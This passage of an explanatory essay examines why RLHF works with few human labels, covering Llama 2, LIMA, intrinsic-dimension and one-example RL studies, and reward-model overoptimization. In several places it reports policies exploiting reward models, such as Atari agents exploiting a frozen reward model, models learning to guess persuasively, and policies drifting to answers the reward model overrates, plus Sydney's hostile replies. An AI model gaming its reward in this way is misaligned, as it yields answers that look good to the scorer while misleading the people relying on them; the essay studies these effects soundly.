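The labels were also numerous compared with the episodes. Meta's last training method was PPO, which ran for 200 to 400 rounds of 512 answers, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 episodes. Ziegler and colleagues had scored up to 400 answers automatically for every human label, but here there were several labels for every PPO episode. (Earlier rounds used a simpler method, in which the model wrote many answers, the reward model picked the best, and the model trained to imitate it.)

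Reward-model accuracy was still rising when Meta stopped collecting labels, and *Llama 2* treats this as a sign that more labels would help. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the final reward model was right only 63% of the time, less often than InstructGPT's reward model was. It was right on 81% of pairs where people had called one answer significantly better and 55% of pairs where they saw almost no difference, so much of the remaining error was on pairs where the choice hardly mattered.

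This doesn't show that Meta needed a million comparisons, because the paper doesn't report how good the chatbot would have been with a tenth as many, and it assumes that a more accurate reward model gives a better chatbot, all else being equal. In its human evaluation, the largest model won 36% of the time against ChatGPT and tied 31.5% of the time, so the two were about level. A few tens of thousands of rankings were enough to turn GPT-3 into a model people strongly preferred to the original, but Meta was trying to match a competitor that had already been trained that way. The early improvements seem to have required far fewer labels than the later ones.

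### Why Meta's team changed its mind

*Llama 2* reports that many on its team began the project preferring supervised annotation because it gives a denser signal. Reinforcement learning was known for instability and seemed to language researchers "a somewhat shadowy field", but it proved highly effective, especially given the money and time it took. In *The Origin and Future of RLHF*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Lambert remarked that the paper sounded like the work of language researchers who were "skeptical and surprised". He added that outsiders couldn't tell what costs Meta had in mind, since it had a huge team and plenty of money.

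This is better evidence of skepticism than most of what survives from before 2017, because the people who held the doubts described them within the same project. But they worried that a comparison carries too little information and that reinforcement learning is unstable, which is closer to LeCun's cake analogy than to the complaint that human judgments cost too much.

The team had begun with demonstrations, and results improved when it set aside millions of examples from other sources in favour of its own. LIMA, an experiment from the same year, had similar results with a small, clean set of answers. The team stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. When it then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model, the model's were often just as good. Paying for more human answers would have gained little, so the team moved its effort to collecting comparisons.

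The paper also gives more general reasons. People vary a lot in how well they write, so a model that imitates them learns the bad answers along with the good and can't become better than the best writer among them. People vary less when they compare two answers, and they can tell when an answer is better than any they could have written, just as most people can judge a painting they couldn't paint. The worst answers gradually disappeared during training.

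Anthropic had some evidence that a model could surpass human writers. It hired professionals to write an assistant's side of conversations, and its workers preferred the model's replies to the professionals' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this because the test may not resemble real use.

### Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning

Yoav Goldberg (2023), a language-processing researcher, had been puzzled about why training a model to imitate good answers wouldn't be enough. One argument, that models benefit from negative feedback, only partly convinced him. A demonstration shows the model a right answer, whereas in reinforcement learning the model tries its own answers and learns which are wrong.

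He had a stronger argument about questions of fact. When a labeler writes the correct answer to an obscure question, imitating it teaches the model to use facts it has already learned, but only if it learned that fact in pretraining. Otherwise, it teaches the model to answer confidently without any basis, a habit that can spread to other questions. The labeler can't avoid this, because nobody knows which facts the model has learned. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers itself, so penalizing false ones discourages guessing.

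A small calculation shows how. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose 2. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

points, which is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. Training on these rewards favours answering when the model is likely to be right and declining otherwise. No set of written answers can teach that rule unless it takes account of what this particular model knows.

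Some of InstructGPT's results also support this. When told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to decline to answer rather than say something false, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

But the argument depends on raters who notice false answers. Anthropic's workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. In its three most confident mistakes on a test of honesty, the reward model scored an expert-sounding but subtly wrong or misleading reply above one that admitted ignorance. A model trained on such rewards learns to guess persuasively, and Bai and colleagues didn't expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

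### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks people were arguing about what had made it so popular. In his January 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF, Christiano wrote that the method wasn't very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

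Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved significantly since GPT-3, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their models were far weaker. OpenAI had released two models in 2022, one with supervised tuning and a later one with RLHF, and the head-to-head comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good written dialogues.

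Habryka doubted that anyone could easily have written those dialogues. He thought RLHF could train for a wider range of goals and gave finer control, especially over the offensive or controversial statements that had caused earlier chatbots to fail. Christiano disagreed about control, because a written answer specifies exactly what the model should say, but he accepted that supervised tuning gave worse results.

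Soon afterwards, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took Sydney as a test of training without RLHF and called that approach economically unviable, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF. The same commenter also argued, independently of that guess, that two models can score almost equally on ordinary test questions and still differ greatly once thousands of people try to make them misbehave. A modest average difference could therefore determine whether a company is willing to sell the product.

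Both men had a stake in how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT, because they were also arguing about whether Christiano's work had sped up a dangerous race between companies. If RLHF had contributed little, Christiano was less responsible for the race.

The closest measurement comes from InstructGPT, which beat a version of the same model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. That is a larger win than "nearly as well" suggests, but it doesn't test Christiano's claim about good dialogues. OpenAI had put far more labelling into the rankings than into the demonstrations, most of which were single answers a sentence or two long. Nobody in this debate could cite an experiment that used the same number of labelling hours for each. If Christiano was right, so few comparisons were enough partly because pretraining and about 13,000 demonstrations had left little for them to add.

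## Why a few thousand judgments can change a large model

If a model learns most of what it needs during pretraining, a few human labels can be enough to train it further. Researchers have offered three other explanations. The change needed may be small, even in a model with billions of parameters. Learning to judge answers may take less data than learning to write them. And one reward model can score any number of the policy's answers, provided a penalty keeps them close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately.

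Most of the best tests used written answers, or mathematics problems that a program can mark, because these are cheaper and easier to control than human preferences. These tests show how little data can change a pretrained model, but not how many comparisons RLHF needs.

### A concept learned from Amazon reviews

In 2017, two years before Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on 5,000 labels, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*). They trained it only to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always the next character, and gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

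As this network reads, it keeps a summary of the text in 4,096 numbers. The team froze the network and trained a simple classifier on those numbers to tell positive sentences about films from negative ones. With about a dozen labelled sentences, the classifier matched some earlier systems that had trained on the full set of thousands, and with a few hundred it beat all of them. Nearly all the useful information was in a single number. On another set of film reviews, a cutoff on that number alone was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 numbers.

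The labels only had to show which of 4,096 numbers to read and whether high values were good or bad. That takes 13 bits of information, about as much as a dozen error-free labels can carry. A network trained from scratch would have had to learn what words are and how "not" changes the meaning of "good".

When the team held the same number at a positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at a negative value it wrote mostly complaints. Pretraining had therefore supplied both the concept of sentiment and the ability to write text that expressed it. If GPT-2 had something similar for happy scenes in novels, Ziegler's labels needed to supply little more than whether to make the text happier or less happy.

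The experiment also showed that extra labels help little when pretraining hasn't supplied the concept. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy nearly stopped rising after about ten labelled examples. Increasing the labels ten-thousandfold added little more than 1 percentage point, and a simpler classifier that counted common phrases ended up slightly ahead. Radford and colleagues suggest that product reviews had taught the network little about hospitality, location or atmosphere. RLHF is less limited because it adjusts the network itself, but using labels to teach a concept is still much harder than using them to select one the network already has.

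### A thousand written answers

Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a system with human concepts might need less feedback. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the stronger claim that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is correct, a small set of examples should be enough.

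"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts paired with good answers. The researchers took 750 of these examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote or adapted the other 250. The training used no comparisons between answers and no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts.

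| LIMA compared with | LIMA's answer was as good or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |

LIMA's percentages include ties, so they somewhat overstate how often people preferred its answers. It still did surprisingly well for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. It tended to beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000, though people preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's 57% of the time.

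In separate tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did not. Filtering the answers for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 sample conversations to the 1,000 examples made the large model much better at long exchanges.

A thousand examples can contain more information than their number suggests. LIMA's training set has about 750,000 tokens. Thinking Machines estimates that typical language-model datasets contain around 1 bit of information per token, so LIMA's would contain about 94 kilobytes. That is more than the maximum of 77 kilobytes that all of InstructGPT's rankings could contain. Much of the information in LIMA's examples concerns particulars, such as how to cook an omelette, but the proportion is unknown.

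LIMA supports Christiano's view that good written dialogues could have replaced RLHF more than it supports any theory of why comparisons work. It also supports Habryka's doubts about control. LIMA's training set had 13 examples of fully or partly refusing a request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

### What style alone doesn't teach

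Style strongly affects how people compare answers to open-ended questions, so Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with right answers, including school mathematics, programming and multi-step questions. They fine-tuned models from three families on sets of 100 to as many as 10,000 examples. Accuracy kept rising roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor.

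GPT-4o then sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

The team trained one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy correctly answered 14.7% of new school mathematics problems, and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it rated the LIMA copy's better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's better 0.24% of the time.

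Most of the evidence that RLHF needs few labels consists of preference rates like these. A model can raise its preference rate a lot by learning a better style, which takes few examples, without getting better at the task. The bias doesn't always appear. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o preferred the specialized copy by 57% to 20%. People may also be less swayed than GPT-4o was by a well-written wrong answer.

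Whether rising accuracy refutes the hypothesis is less clear. A model that solves more problems after 7,500 examples may have learned to reason, or become more reliable at reasoning it could already do. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities, and their experiments can't distinguish between them.

### The hypothesis measured in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

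$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of changes to the parameters. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks that would otherwise be complex, a short program is enough once it has access to a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit.

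Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the score of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. A smaller model's accuracy levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

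A few hundred bytes can bring most of the improvement, while the last few points can take thousands or millions of times as many. Whether adaptation looks superficial therefore depends on the target score, which reconciles much of the evidence from LIMA with the reply to it.

The team also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been pretrained. The best program they found for it scored 1.1% on the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6% for the best program using the pretrained version. This is the most direct evidence here that the improvement depends on pretraining, although the programs used examples and parameter changes instead of human comparisons.

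Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the search that found it, which involved trying many settings and keeping the best results. A 545-byte program shows that very little information needs to end up in the model's instructions, but it doesn't show that 545 bytes of human judgments would be enough to find that program.

### Training on one mathematics problem

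The most extreme result on small data comes from reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. A program gave each attempt 1 point if its final answer matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Training on the best single problem raised the model's score on 500 test problems from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems.

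The sail problem can't have taught the model much mathematics. Before training, the model usually got every step right except the final cube root, and 58% of its attempts gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The stored answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong.

Although the model trained on only one problem, it attempted that problem 1,024 times in each training step, or well over a million times in total. It was solving the problem nearly every time within 100 steps, but its performance on other problems kept improving long afterwards.

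The team then changed the stored answer, and finally removed the reward altogether.

| Training on the sail problem | Score on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Rewarding 12.8, the stored answer | 74.8% |
| Rewarding 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| Rewarding 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave | 57.0% |
| Rewarding 929725, an arbitrary wrong answer | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4% |

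About 70% of the improvement needed no information about which attempts were right. Wang and colleagues say that, for some problems, most of the gain may have come from fixing the format of the model's answers. They say this also accounts for a large part of the gain from the full training set. The 2019 finding that a constant reward improved translations had raised the same suspicion about an earlier kind of model.

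The result also depended on the model. A Llama model's average score on six tests rose only from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on one problem, and to 19.8% with the full set. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in some of its experiments because their pretraining data had improved their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) showed that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than natural ones. A single problem can't contain much physics or biology, so training probably brings out abilities the model already has.

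These experiments support elicitation, but they are a poor guide to how many preferences people need to give. Training without information may tidy up a model's answers to mathematics problems, but it can't make a story happy instead of vividly descriptive. Both are reasonable ways to continue a story, and nothing in the model determines which one people want, so the labels have to supply that information.

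### How small the change can be

A model with hundreds of millions of parameters might seem to need at least that many examples. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many numbers training really needs to adjust. They wrote the model's parameters as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P v,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained values, $v$ is a short list of $d$ numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random rule for spreading those numbers over all the parameters. Training could change only $v$. The smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning was their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension.

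Adjusting 207 numbers was enough for a language model called RoBERTa-Large to recognize whether two sentences were paraphrases, and adjusting 774 was enough for it to recognize whether two questions meant the same thing. When a smaller version was pretrained from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks, meaning how many adjustable numbers each one needed, fell as pretraining went on. Larger models also tended to need fewer adjustable numbers than smaller ones.

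These were classification tasks, which are closer to what a reward model does than to writing. The 90% threshold is also lenient, since always guessing the more common answer on a yes-or-no task is right at least half the time. But random directions are a crude way to change a network, and better-chosen directions might need even fewer numbers.

Statistical theory gives a reason why this should reduce the number of labels. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the prompt and answer. After $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated weights is at most

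$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\delta$ is now the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons, and a reward with 100 times as many features needs about 100 times as many. The total number of parameters in the language model doesn't appear. With 5,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.2 for 200 features and 6.3 for 200,000. Since $C$ is unknown, neither figure means much on its own, but the second error bound is about 32 times as large.

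The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features.
- The features are known in advance and stay fixed.
- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with one reward for everyone.
- The formula measures error mainly along the kinds of difference that people have compared, so it promises little about answers unlike those.

For a language model, the features would be the numbers that the pretrained network computes just before its last layer. The formula therefore assumes that useful features already exist, which is most of what the pretraining explanation has to account for. Given such features, the labels only need to set their weights, much as with the 30 weights in the 2016 driving example. Training a real reward model also changes the features, which the theorem doesn't cover.

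The theorem is roughly connected to the random-direction experiments. When a change to a network is small enough, the network's output varies almost linearly with the $d$ adjustable numbers, so those numbers behave like the theorem's weights. A low intrinsic dimension therefore plausibly means that fewer labels are needed, but this argument doesn't prove anything about a particular model.

Reinforcement learning seems to need even less capacity than supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large table of parameters and learns a correction to it. The correction is built from two much smaller tables, and its rank determines how complicated it can be. At rank 1, the lowest setting, a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training at rank 1 worked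 as well as adjusting every parameter. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank corrections did worse than adjusting every parameter once the data exceeded what they could store.

The rewards supplied much less information than the adjustable numbers could store. The team trained the model on about 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards came to about 320,000 bits, or roughly one bit for every nine adjustable numbers.

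Morris and colleagues shrank the correction much further, to 13 numbers that take up 26 bytes. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 76% to 91%. Training them to imitate written solutions raised it only to 83%. They hypothesize that imitation requires storing the incidental details of each solution along with the useful ones, while a reward distinguishes between them.

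The 15-point gain may be partly due to format, since in another of the paper's evaluations the same model scored 88.2% before training. A set of six mathematics tests, including much harder ones, is a fairer measure. On those tests, adjusting 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while adjusting all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%. Adjusting only 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement that came from adjusting all the parameters.

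Finding a small change can still take a lot of feedback. Finding those 26 bytes for school mathematics took 90,000 scored attempts, with the model making four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. A safe's combination is also short, but it is hard to find if each attempt reveals only that it was wrong. A few thousand labels can be enough to find a small change, provided each label provides useful information about which change to make.

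### Learning to judge and learning to write

Meta's team argued that people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a network needs less data to learn to score answers than to learn to write them.

Training a policy through a reward model usually works better in practice than training it directly on the comparisons. This is puzzling, because neither the reward model nor the policy's own answers add any information about people's preferences, so direct training ought to work at least as well. Under idealized conditions, in which training is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules, both methods provably produce the same policy.

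Judging a path through a maze could be easier than producing one. A network can recognize a good path by checking only that it reaches the exit and doesn't go through walls, but to produce good paths from anywhere in a maze of 20 by 20 squares, it needs a correct direction for each of the 400 squares. Comparisons of whole paths could teach the scoring rule long before they had covered every square.

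The main experiment trained two policies using the comparisons of Reddit summaries from the 2020 project. The first learned directly from the comparisons through Direct Preference Optimization. For the second, the team trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same network. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on those pairs with the same algorithm for the same number of steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when both methods had only a fraction of the comparisons.

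Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the training set with new posts barely changed the result, though it should have helped if extra machine-labelled examples simply made training easier. The advantage remained when every summary came from one model, so it wasn't just that reward models were better at using varied data. The two policies also had the same kind of penalty for moving away from their starting point, so the penalty couldn't explain the difference.

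Two findings support the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. First, a reward model much smaller than the policy identified good summaries about as well as one the policy's size. Second, a separate reward model predicted new preferences better than a policy that scored summaries itself, even though both started from the same network and learned from the same data. The policy has to score a summary by adding up scores for each token, whereas a reward model can score the whole summary at once.

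The team then looked for cases where judging should be no easier than writing. They first cut the summaries to two words, which left hardly any planning to do, and the reward model's advantage fell to about 1 percentage point at most. Next they replaced preferences with a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human-written summary. To score well on this measure, a network must predict the human summary, which it could then write out. The reward model gave no advantage in this case.

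Predicting when an effect will disappear is a stronger test than explaining it afterwards. But two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement, and a reward model may be bad at learning to match a particular text. All these experiments used summarization, and the main one relied on GPT-4o's preferences. The explanation also predicts that the gap will close with enough comparisons, but the experiments didn't reach that point.

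Even if the explanation is right, it accounts for only part of RLHF's data efficiency. Direct Preference Optimization learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. So the advantage of 10 to 12 points is valuable, but it can't be the main reason the comparisons work at all.

### Reusing one reward model safely

Reusing a few thousand judgments to score millions of episodes matters most when a policy needs many attempts to learn, as the Atari agents did. It matters less once the policy has learned what it can from the reward model, which may be why tripling the summarization data barely helped. Reuse also repeats the reward model's mistakes, because a model that overrates an answer will do so every time that answer appears.

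Zhu and colleagues prove that, because of this, a policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward can average at least 0.1 points less reward than the best policy, no matter how many comparisons people supply. This can happen even when the estimates satisfy the square-root formula above.

Suppose people compare answers A and B thousands of times but compare C with A only once, and C wins by luck. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model then pushes C's score as high as the method allows, because C has never lost. More comparisons of A with B won't correct C's score, so a policy that maximizes the score will always choose C.

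The paper's remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward of answers that the comparisons give little information about. With this change, and enough data on the answers a good policy would give, the policy's shortfall also shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty in InstructGPT's training is one form of pessimism. People mostly compare answers that the starting model gives often, so a penalty on answers it rarely gives falls mainly on those that nobody has compared.

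The strength of this protection depends on the size of the error, because each answer's odds grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is its lead in score. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, and the starting model gives C one time in a million. If the reward model wrongly puts C 1.1 points ahead, the best policy gives it about nine times in a million, which does no harm. If the mistake is 5 points, the policy gives C about 2% of the time. The penalty makes moderate errors harmless, but not large ones, and a smaller $\beta$ offers less protection.

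The penalty matters when there is a reward model to exploit. In the 2020 summarization experiment, which used a reward model, too weak a penalty made the summaries worse. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they added the penalty to their training on one problem, and Morris and colleagues left it out when they trained on school mathematics. But in both cases the rewards came from checking the final answer, so there was no reward model to exploit.

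The KL penalty only keeps the policy close to the original model. This explains why the policy can still be good when the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to its training data, but not how the policy learns a preference from so few labels.

### Agents that started from nothing

The robots and Atari agents of 2017 had no pretraining, so pretraining can't explain why they needed so little human data. An easy-to-learn scoring rule and heavy reuse of the reward model are enough to explain most of what they achieved.

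The policy may also have been simpler than it looked. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which six neurons were enough to play certain Atari games adequately. If that is typical, the gap between the information needed to judge and the information needed to play is smaller than the maze example suggests. But an agent still has to find the settings for those few neurons by trial and error.

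Those experiments didn't use a KL penalty because there was no reason to keep the agent close to random behavior. New labels served a similar purpose by correcting the reward model as the agent reached unfamiliar situations. Collecting labels during training can therefore partly substitute for the penalty, and vice versa, since the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and new labels make the reward model accurate in more situations.

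For language models, pretraining is probably the main reason a few thousand judgments are enough. It also seems to be why the necessary change is small, since the intrinsic dimension fell during pretraining. Even after pretraining, though, writing good summaries still seems harder to learn than recognizing them. Otherwise, a separate reward model would have brought no advantage in the summarization experiment.

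The explanations conflict over how much the labels contribute. If most of an improvement would appear even with a wrong or missing reward, as it did on the sail problem, then the labels weren't responsible for it, and their small number needs no further explanation. When people ask for something that training doesn't produce by itself, such as a particular style, the labels must carry real information, and the other explanations matter more. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train copies of one model from different stages of pretraining on the same human comparisons, with and without a separate reward model, and include a run with the preferences shuffled at random.

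## Where small sets of preferences fall short

A few thousand comparisons can greatly improve a model's answers, but the answers get worse again if training against the reward model goes on long enough. Labelers saw this with summaries in 2020, and Atari agents had exploited a frozen reward model in the same way in 2018. Nobody knew how much training a given number of comparisons could support before the answers got worse, because measuring this meant paying people to judge answers at every stage of many training runs.

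### The overoptimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting human labels by treating the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. Then they optimized a policy against a small reward model and tracked the policy's gold score.

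They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains fade. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the small reward model's own score keeps rising. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it still held up to 60,000.

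One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge, though the gold scorer scored it much lower. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold scorer scored slightly higher than the sponge, so the gold scorer makes mistakes too. The curves show how a small model's scores depart from those of the larger gold scorer. Any gap between the gold scorer's scores and people's judgments is additional.

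With reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ was lower for larger ones. A worse reward model therefore costs little at first. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. At $d = 1.5$, a reward model with $\beta = 0.4$ gives a true score of 1.26 and one with $\beta = 0.3$ gives 1.32, which is hardly a difference. But the first peaks at a score of 1.8, and the second can go on to 3.1. (These coefficients are invented.)

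A KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

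With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, adding more raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients didn't follow a simple formula the way they had for model size.

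The minimum of 2,000 comparisons doesn't apply to every task. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write happier stories with 2,500 choices, and Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700. Each of those reward models had to learn one fairly simple goal, whereas the gold scorer's labels reflected everything that makes an answer to any instruction good or bad. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models need just as many comparisons to start improving, but they mention that other experiments at OpenAI contradicted this.

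### Why the first gains are cheap

A reward model trained on a small set of comparisons can work well for choosing among four answers but fail when choosing among 60,000. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a fault that the reward model scores above any good answer. If the policy writes four answers and the reward model picks the best, it will pick a faulty one about once in 2,500 attempts. If the policy writes 60,000, at least one will almost certainly have the fault, and the reward model will pick it. A set of 2,000 comparisons contains only 4,000 answers, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the people comparing them never saw the fault.

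Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. In their simplified model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$. A policy may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, and it knows about quality only from $M$ comparisons. If a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

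$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $p$ is 1%, a policy that moves by $K = 2$ can gain up to $2\sigma$, and about 320 comparisons could be enough. A policy that moves by $K = 10$ could gain up to $4.5\sigma$, slightly more than twice as much, but it would need at least 1.1 million comparisons, over 3,000 times as many.

Aouad and colleagues tested how results depend on the number of comparisons, $M$, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The best true score that small reward models could reach rose very nearly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted badly. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

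This is the best available account of why a small data set can be enough to begin with and far too small later. But no human labelled the data, and the theory assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalize from one answer to another, which is the main reason small data sets work. The figures of 320 and 1.1 million therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for a real project.

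### What more data improves

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters and found that the reward model and the policy scaled differently. The reward model kept improving with more data. In a test on mathematics, with 11,000 questions and up to 40 solutions to each, new questions helped more than new solutions to old questions.

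The policy's scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the team had over 200,000 prompts for it and its reward was still going up. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that adding more newly collected prompts lowered performance. Prompts aren't human labels, though, so neither result shows that extra judgments are useless.

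Larger policies also gained less from training with the same reward model. Training added an average of 4.4 points to the reasoning scores of a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9 points to those of a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had also found that larger policies gained less. A larger model starts out better, so a fixed reward model has less to correct.

In 2025, two teams trained reward models on millions of comparisons. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The team could treat any two answers to the same question as a comparison if their vote totals differed, so it got 15 million pairs without hiring raters. It then checked which skills improved as the training data grew.

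| What the reward model had to do | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot planted errors and well-written answers that miss the point | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Pick the correct answer in mathematics, programming and science | No improvement | Improved on some tests, got worse on harder ones | Improved |
| Predict which answer people or GPT-4 would prefer | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

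The bottom row shows the task that people invented reward models for. The team suspects that Stack Exchange voters and the people behind the tests want different things. For example, the voters seem to value brevity more.

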